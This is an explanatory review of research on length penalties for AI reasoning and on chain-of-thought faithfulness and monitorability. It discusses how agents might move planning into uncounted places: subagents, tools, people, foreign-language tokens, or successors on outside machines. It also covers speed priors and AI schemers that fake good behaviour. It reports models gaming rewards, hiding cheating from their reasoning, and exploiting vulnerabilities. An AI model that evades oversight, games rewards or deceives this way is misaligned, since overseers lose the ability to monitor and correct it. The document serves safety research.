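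### Answers that change between attempts

Changes in faithfulness were more closely tied to how consistently the models answered than to how long their reasoning was. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Across the 15 versions, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. With so few versions, the correlation of 0.46 could be due to chance.

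On the diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99 percent of the others, and in its reasoning it named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, when asked for 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" 91 percent of the time for patients with diabetic glucose, about half the time for prediabetic patients, and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4 to 83.5 percent, and its NSG from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. In its reasoning it still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and an observer could predict its answers for prediabetic patients little better than by chance.

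The ceiling on NSG gives a rough estimate of how much of each loss came from inconsistency. Before training, Qwen3-4B's NSG was 32.7 percent, about half its ceiling of 64.0. The group-relative penalty lowered the ceiling by 14.8 points. If NSG had stayed at the same fraction of the ceiling, it would have fallen by about 7.6 points. It fell by about 9.5, so inconsistency explains about 80 percent of the loss. By this method, inconsistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 versions that became less faithful.

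Qwen3-4B with L1 is the main exception. When it was asked for 512 or 1,000 tokens, inconsistency explains only about a quarter of the loss, so the reasoning itself became less informative about the model's decisions. This is the study's best support for the idea that short reasoning leaves out what an observer needs.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found a related pattern with a different measure. They counted a model's reasoning as unfaithful to the extent that each step statistically depended on earlier steps that did not logically support it. On mathematics and questions that require several inferences, models were more uncertain about their answers when their reasoning was less faithful. A model that is uncertain about an answer is more likely to change it on another attempt. The link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers was weak or inconsistent, so an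 accuracy test may not reveal unfaithful reasoning.

The same is true of some of the shortened models. After training with the group-relative penalty, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 89 to 90 percent on a standard mathematics test and fell from 87 to 85 percent on general knowledge. Its NSG fell by almost ten points.

In the diabetes case, it is fair to say that the model is inconsistent and isn't hiding anything. That matters if the worry is deception, but much less if someone reads the reasoning to decide whether to rely on the model. A doctor who read several of these explanations would conclude that the model bases its decisions on glucose, and would be wrong about how it assesses the next patient.

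Shortening reasoning doesn't always make answers less consistent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a bank's marketing calls, L1 training raised its consistency from 74.7 percent to between 83 and 85 percent and its NSG by about 20 points. Like Zeng and colleagues, they had no control model trained without length pressure, so some of the change in consistency may come from retraining itself.

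### Questions on which the model changes its mind

A checker mostly wants to know when a model would behave differently, and an average over all questions can hide how little the reasoning helps with that. In Mayne's study, much of the benefit of explanations came from correcting predictors that too often predicted the model would change its answer. Among cases in which the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35 percent of the time without the explanation and 18 percent of the time with it.

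Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that when the answer changed, reading the original models' reasoning made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, whereas a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. Since the reasoning helped overall, the gain must have come entirely from questions where the answer stayed the same. In ten of the 15 shortened versions, accuracy on the changed answers fell by another 3 to 8 points.

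In one example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, low for one and medium for the other. The original Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the first patient and "yes" for the second. In its reasoning about the first, it considered genetic risk, set it aside and settled on glucose. All three predictors that read this reasoning wrongly expected "no" for the second patient, while all three that hadn't read it were right.

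This weakness existed before any length penalty, and shortening made it worse. Mayne and colleagues caution that NSG describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The folder with no other copy is one such case.

### What a monitor still noticed

The monitorability tests were more encouraging. In one, the model helped a user make a decision, and the conversation included information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or in something like emails or browsing history. The monitor, a DeepSeek model that read only the reasoning, had to decide whether the model had been sycophantic, meaning that it had adjusted its answer to please the user.

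No model with shortened reasoning scored more than 0.08 below its original on this test, although some wrote 70 percent less. Even in the shortest reasoning, the models usually began by summarizing the user's profile and then related their answer to it.

The other test used 150 medical exam questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a sentence claiming that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer, or that doctors gave that diagnosis most often. Most of the shortened models lost 0.1 or less. But with L1 and a request for 512 tokens, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. According to the monitor, Qwen3-8B ignored the cue in 40 percent of its reasoning under this setting, up from 6 percent before training.

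How far training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to the original predicted the loss of monitorability better than the final length did, with a correlation of 0.68. Olmo3-7B under the 512-token request wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A lack of room to mention the cue therefore doesn't fully explain the loss, and a developer can't set one minimum length and expect it to protect monitorability in every model.

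The three models that lost the most monitorability also became much less capable. Under the 512-token request, their accuracy on the standard mathematics test fell by 20 to 24 percentage points. An agent with a success floor close to the original model's accuracy couldn't shorten its reasoning this much on such problems. An agent with a floor of 65 percent could, and it would have reason to because it minimizes tokens.

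A good monitorability score doesn't mean that the model is harder to influence. The cue about the most common diagnosis raised Olmo3-7B's probability of giving the wrong answer by 25 points before training with the group-relative penalty and by 39 points after. The models didn't become more sycophantic, though. The effect of the user's views changed by less than 3 points in 22 of 26 comparisons and shrank in the other four.

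### Why earlier work expected worse

Korbak and colleagues described a possible problem, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the monitorability test, for a similar concern. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. However, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect, although some of their models switched to reasoning in Chinese.

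These studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Each of the two experiments used a single length penalty and measured only monitorability, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three penalties that affect the model in different ways. They found little loss of monitorability under moderate shortening and a clear loss under the 512-token request. The loss in the toy tasks is compatible with the sycophancy result if the toy-task penalty was strong relative to what those tasks needed.

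The training problems probably matter too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only on competition mathematics, where there is no user to please and no colleague's opinion to follow. The penalty never directly discouraged admitting such influences, so the models may have learned to write less without learning to omit those admissions. Penalizing tokens on the same tasks that the monitor checks would directly discourage the admissions, and the result could be worse for monitoring.

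Lewis-Lim and colleagues place length penalties between two other kinds of training. Rewarding only correct answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it made reasoning more faithful before the improvement leveled off. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized signs of cheating in the reasoning, and their models kept cheating but no longer showed it there. A length penalty affects how much a model writes, not what it writes, which may be why its effects were milder.

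### Does a checker need long reasoning?

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that longer reasoning is more informative. Asking for more reasoning made it slightly more informative for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no more informative for GPT-5.2. Across eight models, longer reasoning was very slightly less helpful for predicting the model's behavior, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.06. But harder questions may both lengthen the reasoning and make the model harder to predict. For the Qwen3 models, explanations written for the user averaged 135 words and were more useful than the full reasoning, which averaged 722.

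This suggests a fix that takes little computation, in which the agent reasons briefly and then writes a short explanation. The explanation would probably help someone who wants to know which factors the model uses. It would be a weaker safeguard against misbehavior, because developers train a model's final text to look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues value the reasoning because developers usually don't train it this way, so a model may write things there that it has learned to leave out of its answers.

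Another approach is to check whether the shortened reasoning is still complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). They rate only correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably needed to reason. Five models scored between 95 and 100 percent on both. Length doesn't affect the ratings, so a developer could use them to see whether a penalty had removed necessary steps. But coverage wouldn't fall if the agent dropped a check that didn't change the answer, because such a check isn't a necessary step.

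Developers can also train for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some that had lost it through compression. If an agent is penalized 0.00005 per token, a reward of more than 0.001 would make the 20-token sentence about a skipped check worth writing. A designer who sets a success floor could also require a minimum monitorability score. But both changes put pressure on what the model writes, and Baker's result shows that such pressure can make reasoning less revealing. The designer would therefore need to test the trained agent with questions, cues and monitors not used in its training.

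Nobody has run these tests on an agent like the one that deletes folders. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using the SHADE-Arena benchmark, which adds a hidden, harmful objective to long, multi-step tasks and measures whether a monitor notices. In their preliminary experiments, even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to evaluate, and the models they could train were much smaller.

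## Does a price on thinking limit planning or move it somewhere uncounted?

A monitor can read only what a model writes, and a token penalty usually applies only to that text. An agent can therefore lower its penalty by planning less, as the designer intended, or by planning somewhere its computation isn't counted.

Suppose an agent can solve a task with 10,000 tokens of its own reasoning, or by sending a 200-token request to another model, which uses 50,000 tokens and returns a 300-token answer. If the designer counts only the tokens that pass through the first agent, delegating takes 500 tokens instead of 10,000, even though the total is about five times as large. If both plans meet the success floor, the agent will delegate, and the penalty will have increased the amount of planning.

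### Planning done during training

A network can do much of its planning during training, before anyone gives it a task. It produces many answers to similar problems, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The network can later produce a good answer without comparing alternatives, much as people do once a plan has become a habit.

In Kinniment's slot-machine model, planning done during training weakens the restraint that a price on thinking puts on the agent. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the agent accepts the first plan worth more than 0.8, so it examines five plans on average and accepts one worth 0.9 on average. Suppose training has already compared 5,000 plans and stored the best, which is worth about 0.9998. The agent can then use that plan without drawing any plans itself. Suppose also that one plan in 1,000 gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the goal. An agent that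 draws its own plans would pick such a plan about 0.5 percent of the time, but training would have found and stored one more than 99 percent of the time.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures how much models can work out without writing anything. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer, and compares their results with the time a person would need for each question. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days.

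They also measured difficulty in tokens, using the shortest successful attempt out of eight by o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The earlier penalty of 0.00005 per token would subtract 0.075 from an agent's score for writing 1,500 tokens, but nothing for doing the same work inside the network.

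Another model estimated some of the human times, and some questions test factual recall, so the results don't measure reasoning alone. But Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because forcing an immediate answer may put reasoning models at a disadvantage. They measured how well models can reason unseen and didn't test whether models hide reasoning in practice. They also tested existing models, so the trend can't show whether a length penalty makes a network better at silent reasoning.

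Written reasoning still matters for longer tasks. An earlier study of software tasks found that the length of task models can manage with a chain of thought doubled every 182 days, which is about twice as fast as the growth without one. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of silent reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term scheming. If the trend in silent reasoning continues, those three minutes will become about 25 by 2030.

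Counting arithmetic operations instead of tokens would include some of the planning that a token count misses, because even a one-word answer takes a full pass through the network, and a larger network does more arithmetic in each pass. But a pass takes the same arithmetic whether the network recalls a modest plan or an extreme one, and a count taken while the agent works can't include search done during training. The designer would have to change the training, for example by giving every plan above the success floor the same reward, so that training doesn't favor a success probability of 0.9998 over 0.95.

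### Tokens and languages outside the count

An agent can also write the same thoughts in a form that the counter undercounts. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that in MacDermott's experiment, models under a word-count penalty learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is normally written without spaces, so a program that separates words at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word. Counting tokens would have removed most of this advantage, since the network also produces Chinese one token at a time. In a similar case years earlier, Graves's networks kept their expected number of steps close to one while running ten.

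DeepSeek penalizes a model for each reasoning token it writes. A model working as a coding agent also writes answers, tool requests and program files, which don't add to the penalty. It could write its plan as a long comment in a file and read it back on the next turn.

DeepSeek's tests suggest that its model does not move most of its planning into its answers and files at low effort. Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 made the model's total output about 2.5 times as long. The total would have changed much less if the model had only moved its plans. However, this compares two levels of penalty and does not include a model trained without one.

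Some computation takes place on tokens that contain no reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without reasoning in writing first. Adding meaningless filler before the answer, such as a row of numbers, raised accuracy from 45 to 51 percent. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. The network apparently works on the problem while it processes the extra tokens. The experimenter supplied the filler here, but an agent that writes prompts for itself could supply its own.

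Counting every token that a model reads or writes would cover filler, Chinese text and plans hidden in comments. It would also cover steganography, or reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, because that text still takes tokens even if a monitor doesn't recognize it as reasoning.

The drawback is that reading then adds to the penalty. At 0.00005 per token, an agent would lose 0.5 by opening a 10,000-token document, so it might guess its contents instead. A designer could set a lower penalty for tokens the agent reads than for tokens it writes, just as many commercial providers charge less for input than for output.

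### Tools, programs and other models

An agent can start a large search with very little text. For example, it might write a 100-token program that tests a million delivery routes and prints the shortest. Comparing three routes in its own chain of thought could easily take more tokens than writing that program.

Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, gives a formal account of the gap. A call to another agent has an orchestration cost, which covers the request and the reply, and an agentic cost, which covers everything the other agent does in between. If the request has $q$ tokens, the reply has $r$ tokens and the hidden work costs $A$, the total is

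$$\alpha q + \beta r + A$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the prices of a token in each direction. The caller sees only the first two terms. Two requests of the same length might lead to a quick lookup or to a long search with repeated repairs. With commercial services, $A$ may appear only on the bill or in the provider's usage reports.

Delegation can also reduce total computation. Wang shows that a helper that keeps its intermediate results can do some tasks equally well with fewer tokens than one that keeps nothing between requests. To answer 20 separate questions about a 10,000-token document, a helper without memory has to read 200,000 tokens, while one with memory may read the document only once. So a designer can't assume that all delegation is a way to avoid the price on thinking.

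Many current systems already do much of their work where a price on the main agent's tokens wouldn't count it. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system that directs its main agent to hand long searches to subagents, which are copies of a model working on smaller tasks. The subagents return a condensed result, and the main agent can't observe how they reached it. *The Harness Effect* (2026) says of a similar design that "the parent loop does not pay for the child's exploration". Delegating is useful because a model can keep only so much text in view, and raw search results would crowd out its planning. But if a designer penalized only the main agent's tokens, the main agent's best option on almost any long task would be to hand over the work.

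The hidden work can be very large. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), one main agent started 141 subagents to write computer-checked proofs for problems from a university mathematics competition. The 55 subagents that proved intermediate results used 738 million tokens, an average of about 13 million each.

Agents also readily delegate. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the main agent usually started three to five subagents at once, though the researchers had neither required nor suggested this. Some developers encourage delegation. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model with an added reward for parallel work, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), and the model can start up to 100 subagents.

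These agents moved large amounts of planning out of the main count, but none of them was trying to lower a penalty on its own tokens, so they don't show that a penalty causes this. Delegation is also more useful to stronger models. *The Harness Effect* scored how reliably six models delegated. The two strongest scored 0.86 and 0.85, while the fast, less capable models scored between 0.42 and 0.45.

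### People

An agent can also have a person do the thinking. The agent that deletes old folders could skip its 200-token check and ask the user, "Is there another copy?", which takes about ten tokens. This might be safer if the user knows the answer. But if each check takes a person two minutes, 1,000 requests take about 33 hours of work to save the one folder that has no other copy. After a few hundred identical questions, the person may start answering yes without looking.

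A designer could set a price for each question the agent asks, based on the wages of the people who answer. That wouldn't cover thinking that the agent causes without asking for it. If the agent returns ten unranked plans or unchecked work, the reader has to choose a plan or check the work, but a counter would not record this as delegation. A penalty on computation might therefore make the agent look efficient while the people around it work harder.

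### The lazy builder

The route that matters most for safety is building a new agent. *Mild optimization* argues that building a maximizer, an agent that searches for the highest possible score, will often be a plan that meets a success floor. Maximizers are usually very good at completing tasks, and building one need not take much effort. The article compares the agent to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work because that is easier.

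A satisficing agent is willing to build another satisficing agent, but just as willing to build a maximizer. The article calls such an agent reflectively consistent, because it approves of its own way of thinking, but not reflectively stable, because it approves of other ways too.

An agent that minimizes its own computation may prefer to hand the work to a maximizer. Suppose the agent needs at least a 95 percent chance of success. It can plan the work itself with 3,000 tokens and succeed 95 percent of the time, or it can write 400 tokens of instructions that start an unrestricted copy of itself, which succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. Both plans meet the requirement, but starting the copy takes less computation when the copy's own tokens aren't counted.

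The new optimizer doesn't have to be a complete agent. According to the article, many steps in a plan are as easy to carry out by taking the best option as by taking any good one. A program that returns the first plan to score above 0.95 is about as long as one that returns the best of a million plans. If the designer counts only the tokens that the agent writes, the agent has no reason to prefer the milder program. Counting processor time would reveal a large difference, because the milder program examines only 20 plans on average when plan scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the other examines a million.

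*Mild optimization* therefore calls for the optimizing power of anything the agent creates to count against the agent, including optimizers that arise as a side effect. Building a second agent that is itself mild could still be acceptable.

### Whose thinking should count?

That requirement is hard to turn into a definition because, as *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* notes, the agent should be responsible for thinking that it delegates or that its successors do, but not for all future human thinking.

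One possible rule counts every program the agent starts toward the computation it must minimize. The agent could avoid this by persuading a person to start the program, or by changing a program that is already running. A broader rule would count all computation that wouldn't have happened without the agent. This covers every successor, however the agent arranged it, but it also covers human thinking. Suppose a medical agent saves a patient who then lives another 40 years. At 16 waking hours a day, the rule would add about 234,000 hours of the patient's thinking to the agent's total, so it would favor letting the patient die.

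Exempting human brains removes that incentive but lets the agent hand its planning to people again. It also doesn't settle whether to count the computers that people use. If the agent discovers a better method of weather forecasting and meteorologists run it for decades, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the forecasts count as the agent's delegated thinking or the meteorologists' own.

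If a designer counted only computation that serves the agent's goal, the count would still include planning by the patient's doctors, who also want the patient to recover and would have planned for it anyway. The designer would need a way to separate the agent's planning from that of people who share its goal. Designers of impact penalties face a similar problem, because they have to decide which later events the agent caused.

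A deadline doesn't stop an agent from moving its planning somewhere uncounted. If the count ends when the task does, the agent can start a successor just before the end. If only the agent's own running time counts, it can build a capable successor in the first minute and switch itself off.

### Would the agent look for a way out?

Kinniment accepts that any real charge will have such gaps, and expects that delegating would score extremely well for an agent able to do it. But she argues that the agent is still charged for its thinking until it has moved computation elsewhere, so it takes the first plan it finds that is good enough. If good ordinary plans are plentiful, the agent will usually pick one before it considers a way around the charge. Even a badly designed charge could therefore make the agent less likely to get around it.

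A quantilizer has the same kind of protection. If an action drawn from its base distribution has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of building a maximizer, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent of that distribution has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one.

The protection has to hold at every step, however. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping the charge at each step. The chance that it escapes at least once in $n$ steps is

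$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If the chance per step is one in 1,000, the cumulative risk is about 10 percent after 100 steps, 63 percent after 1,000 and more than 99 percent after 5,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1 percent, the chance per step must be about one in 100,000. Kinniment also concludes that the probability approaches certainty over time unless the chance per step is very low, the number of steps is limited, or some other technique keeps the agent mild.

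An agent that fully escapes the price on thinking has no reason to think less, so it searches as hard as a maximizer. A partial escape lowers the price, so the agent searches more and becomes more likely to find another escape. Kinniment warns that this could produce sudden changes in behavior.

The slot-machine model shows how sudden such escapes could be. Suppose one plan in 5,000 is a partial escape that cuts the cost of each further draw to a quarter, and the agent always accepts such a plan when it draws one. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the agent accepts 20 percent of ordinary plans, so about one accepted plan in 1,000 is an escape. After an escape, the cost falls to 0.005 and the agent accepts only 10 percent of ordinary plans. It then draws about twice as many plans on average before stopping, so it is about twice as likely to find another escape.

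| Partial escapes so far | Cost per draw | Share of ordinary plans accepted | Chance of another escape per step | Average steps until the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 10% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 2 | 0.00125 | 5% | 0.4% | 250 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 125 |

Each wait is half as long as the one before, so the waits add up to about 2,000 steps no matter how many escapes there are. In that time, ten partial escapes would cut the price of thinking by a factor of about a million. The first escape comes after about 1,000 steps, so an engineer who watched only the first few hundred would probably see a well-behaved agent.

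Kinniment's argument also depends on how long the agent expects to work. Suppose an escape would cut a task from 3,000 tokens to 200, and that looking for one takes 500 tokens and succeeds 1 percent of the time. On a single task, looking saves an average of 28 tokens, which is less than the 500 it uses. If the agent expects 1,000 such tasks and the escape would last, looking saves an average of 28,000 tokens. Giving each agent one short task and then starting afresh would therefore strengthen the protection, as long as nothing the agent built survives the restart.

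Training is a more serious problem for Kinniment's reply, because it can find a gap without any agent looking for one. Suppose a model writes one answer in 10,000 in a form that the counter undercounts. In a million training answers, this happens about 100 times, and each time the answer earns a higher reward than similar answers, so training reinforces the habit. The models that switched to Chinese and Graves's networks probably found their gaps this way. Kinniment's protection applies to an agent choosing among plans, and gives no reason to expect training to stop at the first adequate solution.

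### Deciding and doing

Kinniment doubts that a penalty could apply to deliberation alone. For example, when a coding agent runs its program to see whether the program works, it is both carrying out its plan and choosing what to do next. If execution carried no penalty, the agent could test 1,000 complete plans in a simulator and record the tests as execution.

Penalizing every token, including those used to carry out a job, would make an agent refuse long jobs as well as hard ones. At 0.00005 per token, a job that takes 1,000,000 tokens would lower the score by 50, while success would raise it by only 1.

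But a charge on the total can also encourage planning. If a cleverer method would cut execution from 1,000,000 tokens to 100,000, the agent comes out ahead as long as finding it takes fewer than 900,000 tokens. So much planning may be good engineering, but it is the opposite of a mild search. The charge limits planning only when the possible savings in execution are small. Kinniment suggests designing systems in which executing a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan.

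### Counting more, capping and limiting delegation

A designer who controls the helpers can easily count their work. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) trains a coordinating model with a cost that covers every subtask following from a decision. That cost includes the output tokens of all the models that work on those subtasks, weighted by price, but not the tokens they read. *COLLATOR* (2026) counts both input and output tokens, and gives more weight to tokens from more capable models. However, its reward for saving tokens has upper and lower limits, so once the helpers have used enough tokens to lose the whole bonus, using more doesn't reduce the reward further. DeepSeek's maximum deduction has the same weakness.

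Counting calls is a simpler but less accurate way to measure computation. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) penalizes an agent for long responses and for making more than a target number of tool calls. Lowering the target from eight calls to four reduced accuracy by 3.14 percentage points, which the paper attributes partly to less cross-checking. A penalty per call also encourages the agent to make a few very large requests, because a call that triggers 50,000 tokens of work counts the same as a quick lookup.

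*History Matters* (2026) treats delegation as a way of dividing costs between agents, which can exchange an internal budget. A designer could use such a budget to prevent agents from getting extra tokens by delegating. An agent that gave a helper 10,000 tokens from its own allowance would have 10,000 fewer left, so delegating would help only if the helper did the work better or with fewer tokens.

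A hard cap works however the agent reasons, because outside software enforces it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on accounting tasks with a limit of 5 million tokens per task. When an agent reaches the limit, the software cancels any running subagents and discards their work, so the agent gains little by leaving subagents unfinished. The cap did not hurt performance, and three models scored slightly higher with it than with unlimited tokens, perhaps because they could see how much remained and settled on an answer. But a limit of 5 million tokens would not stop an agent from writing 400 tokens of instructions for a successor on another machine.

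| Where the planning goes | Charge for total computation | Cap on total computation | Limit on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into training | Not counted | Not limited | No effect |
| Into uncounted tokens or languages | Counted | Limited | No effect |
| Into tools and models that the designer runs | Counted | Limited | Limited |
| Into outside services | Counted if the provider reports usage | Limited if the provider reports usage | Limited if the agent can't reach them |
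| Onto people | Not counted | Not limited | Limited only for direct questions |
| Into a successor on outside machines | Not counted | Not limited | Limited if the agent can't reach them |

Limits on delegation are useful mainly where nobody can count the computation. The subagents in *SearchSwarm* can't start subagents of their own. If each agent may start five subagents, this rule keeps the total at five, whereas three levels of delegation would allow 155. The rule doesn't limit how much work each subagent does, so that needs a separate cap.

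Forbidding delegation would lower performance on some tasks. *SwarmBench* (2026) adds up the cost in dollars of a main agent and all its subagents. When a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent got the same average budget as a team built on the same model, the team still did better on three of four tasks. Agents would therefore still have a good reason to delegate if their subagents' costs were counted.

Token use is easiest to count and limit at a point that every request must pass through. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system in which an expensive model plans and small models on a local machine do the routine work. A relay between the agent software and the models sends each call to the right model, and a designer could count tokens there without relying on the agent's own report.

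The designer would also have to stop the agent from getting around the relay. DeepSeek frequently saw agents try to game their rewards during training. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or obtained leaked answers from software package servers. In response, DeepSeek gave each agent's environment its own security profile and set detailed rules for what the agent could reach over the network.

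## Would a penalty on computation select against deceptive systems?

DeepSeek's engineers could respond to reward gaming because they noticed it. A system that behaved well throughout training only so that it could be released with a different goal intact would be much harder to notice, because it would pass every test its trainers gave it.

Some alignment researchers hope that a penalty on computation would make training less likely to produce a deceptive system. An agent penalized for its own computation decides when to stop searching or whether to delegate, but a penalty during training would affect which program ends up making those decisions. Many programs, some honest and some deceptive, might do well enough in training, and the penalty would favor the one that does so with the least computation.

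### Schmidhuber's speed prior

A prior is a set of probabilities that someone assigns before seeing any evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over programs in which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. It favors short programs, even if they run slowly.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted to favor fast programs as well as short ones. His *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) treats the history of the universe as the output of a program and assumes that whatever ran the program had limited resources. Everything that the most efficient method can't compute within time $t$ shares a total probability of $1/t$, so the chance of the universe lasting 1,024 times longer than it already has is at most 1 in 1,024. Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) presents the idea as a way to make predictions that a computer can calculate, which Solomonoff's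 prior does not allow.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant with a simple formula. Each program $p$ that produces the observed data contributes

$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t}$$

to the data's probability, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits and $t$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore matters exactly as much as adding one bit. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 1,000,000 steps, while another has 115 bits and takes 1,000. The 100-bit program is a thousand times slower but gets about 33 times as much weight.

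Filan and colleagues prove that this prior predicts well. If a reasonably fast program generates the data, the number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. But calculating the prior can take an impractically long time, so nobody could use it directly to train a large neural network.

Alignment researchers use the term "speed prior" more loosely. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) applies it to a class of preferences, some for programs that run quickly and others for small or shallow circuits. The length penalties that developers already use in training are a rough version of such a preference.

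### Why deception should take more computation

An honest program has the goal its trainers reward, so it can start on the task immediately. A deceptive program has a different goal, so it must first work out that doing well in training will help it later, and then what its trainers want. It must also check whether its chance to act has come, because otherwise it would pretend forever. The task itself takes both programs the same amount of computation. If the honest program needs 1,000 steps in total and the deceptive one 1,100, a penalty on computation favors the honest one.

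*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from 2022, points out that a deceptive program can save some of this work by storing conclusions instead of rederiving them. It compares three programs.

| Program | What it stores | What it computes on each task | Length compared with honest | Time compared with honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close approximation of the trainers' goal | The task | – | – |
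| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Why to please the trainers, what they want, and the task | Shorter | Longer |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The test and the task | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |

The fast deceptive program might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. If it finds them, it concludes that it has been deployed. This program is slightly longer and slower than the honest one.

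The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower than the alternative, so the result depends on how strongly training favors short programs and fast ones. The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before finding the right one. Its anonymous author admits that this intuition is vague.

The post also proposes training a network with only a few passes over each problem, then allowing slightly more if it doesn't perform well enough. Suppose an honest program needs six passes and a simple deceptive one needs eight. A designer who adds one pass at a time will stop at six, where only the honest program can do the job, but one who goes straight from four to eight could get either. The increases must therefore be smaller than the extra computation that deception takes, and nobody knows how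 much that is.

Hubinger discusses a similar hope for a system that answers questions about what another AI knows. An honest version reads the answer off the AI's reasoning. A dishonest version works out what a person would believe and gives that as its answer, which means simulating much of a human mind. If the simulation takes more computation than reading the AI's reasoning, a speed prior favors the honest version. Hubinger thinks this argument is fragile, since the honest version may need a much longer program to translate the AI's concepts into human ones.

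### How large is the extra cost?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates how much extra computation schemers would need, using the term for AIs that fake good behavior in training to gain power later. He separates three kinds of extra reasoning.

Deciding to play along is probably the easiest part of scheming. Working out when to escape could be much harder if people monitor the system and set traps for it. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep staging fake opportunities. Sabotaging its overseers' work in the meantime would take the most reasoning, just as sabotaging the Manhattan Project would have been harder for a spy than seeming loyal. But a schemer can wait for its chance to escape without sabotaging anything.

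Carlsmith estimates how much computation a schemer uses to decide to play along by imagining a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence and needs at least ten to reach the decision. Ten steps are 0.1 percent of its computation. But a schemer can have a simpler goal than an honest system, which saves some of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a very large network's parameters, or 0.0001 percent. The share of computation added is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved, so he judges that the schemer's disadvantage in speed probably outweighs its advantage in simplicity.

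That comparison treats a percentage of computation as worth about as much as the same percentage of parameters, but they count very differently under a prior like Schmidhuber's. In the formula from Filan and colleagues, taking 0.1 percent more time divides a program's weight by 1.001, while saving a single bit doubles it. A deceptive program that took 0.1 percent more time would therefore get more weight even if its simpler goal saved only one bit, and Carlsmith's upper estimate for the saving is a million parameters. For a penalty on computation to select against deception, the preference for speed would have to be far stronger than the one in the speed prior.

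Carlsmith says that both effects could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how much room the network gets for written reasoning or how early its developers stop training. A difference of 0.1 percent matters only if training is strict enough to respond to it. Developers could put deceptive systems at a greater disadvantage by giving systems less time, making them plan in readable text, or setting traps that take more reasoning to recognize.

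### Avoiding the cost

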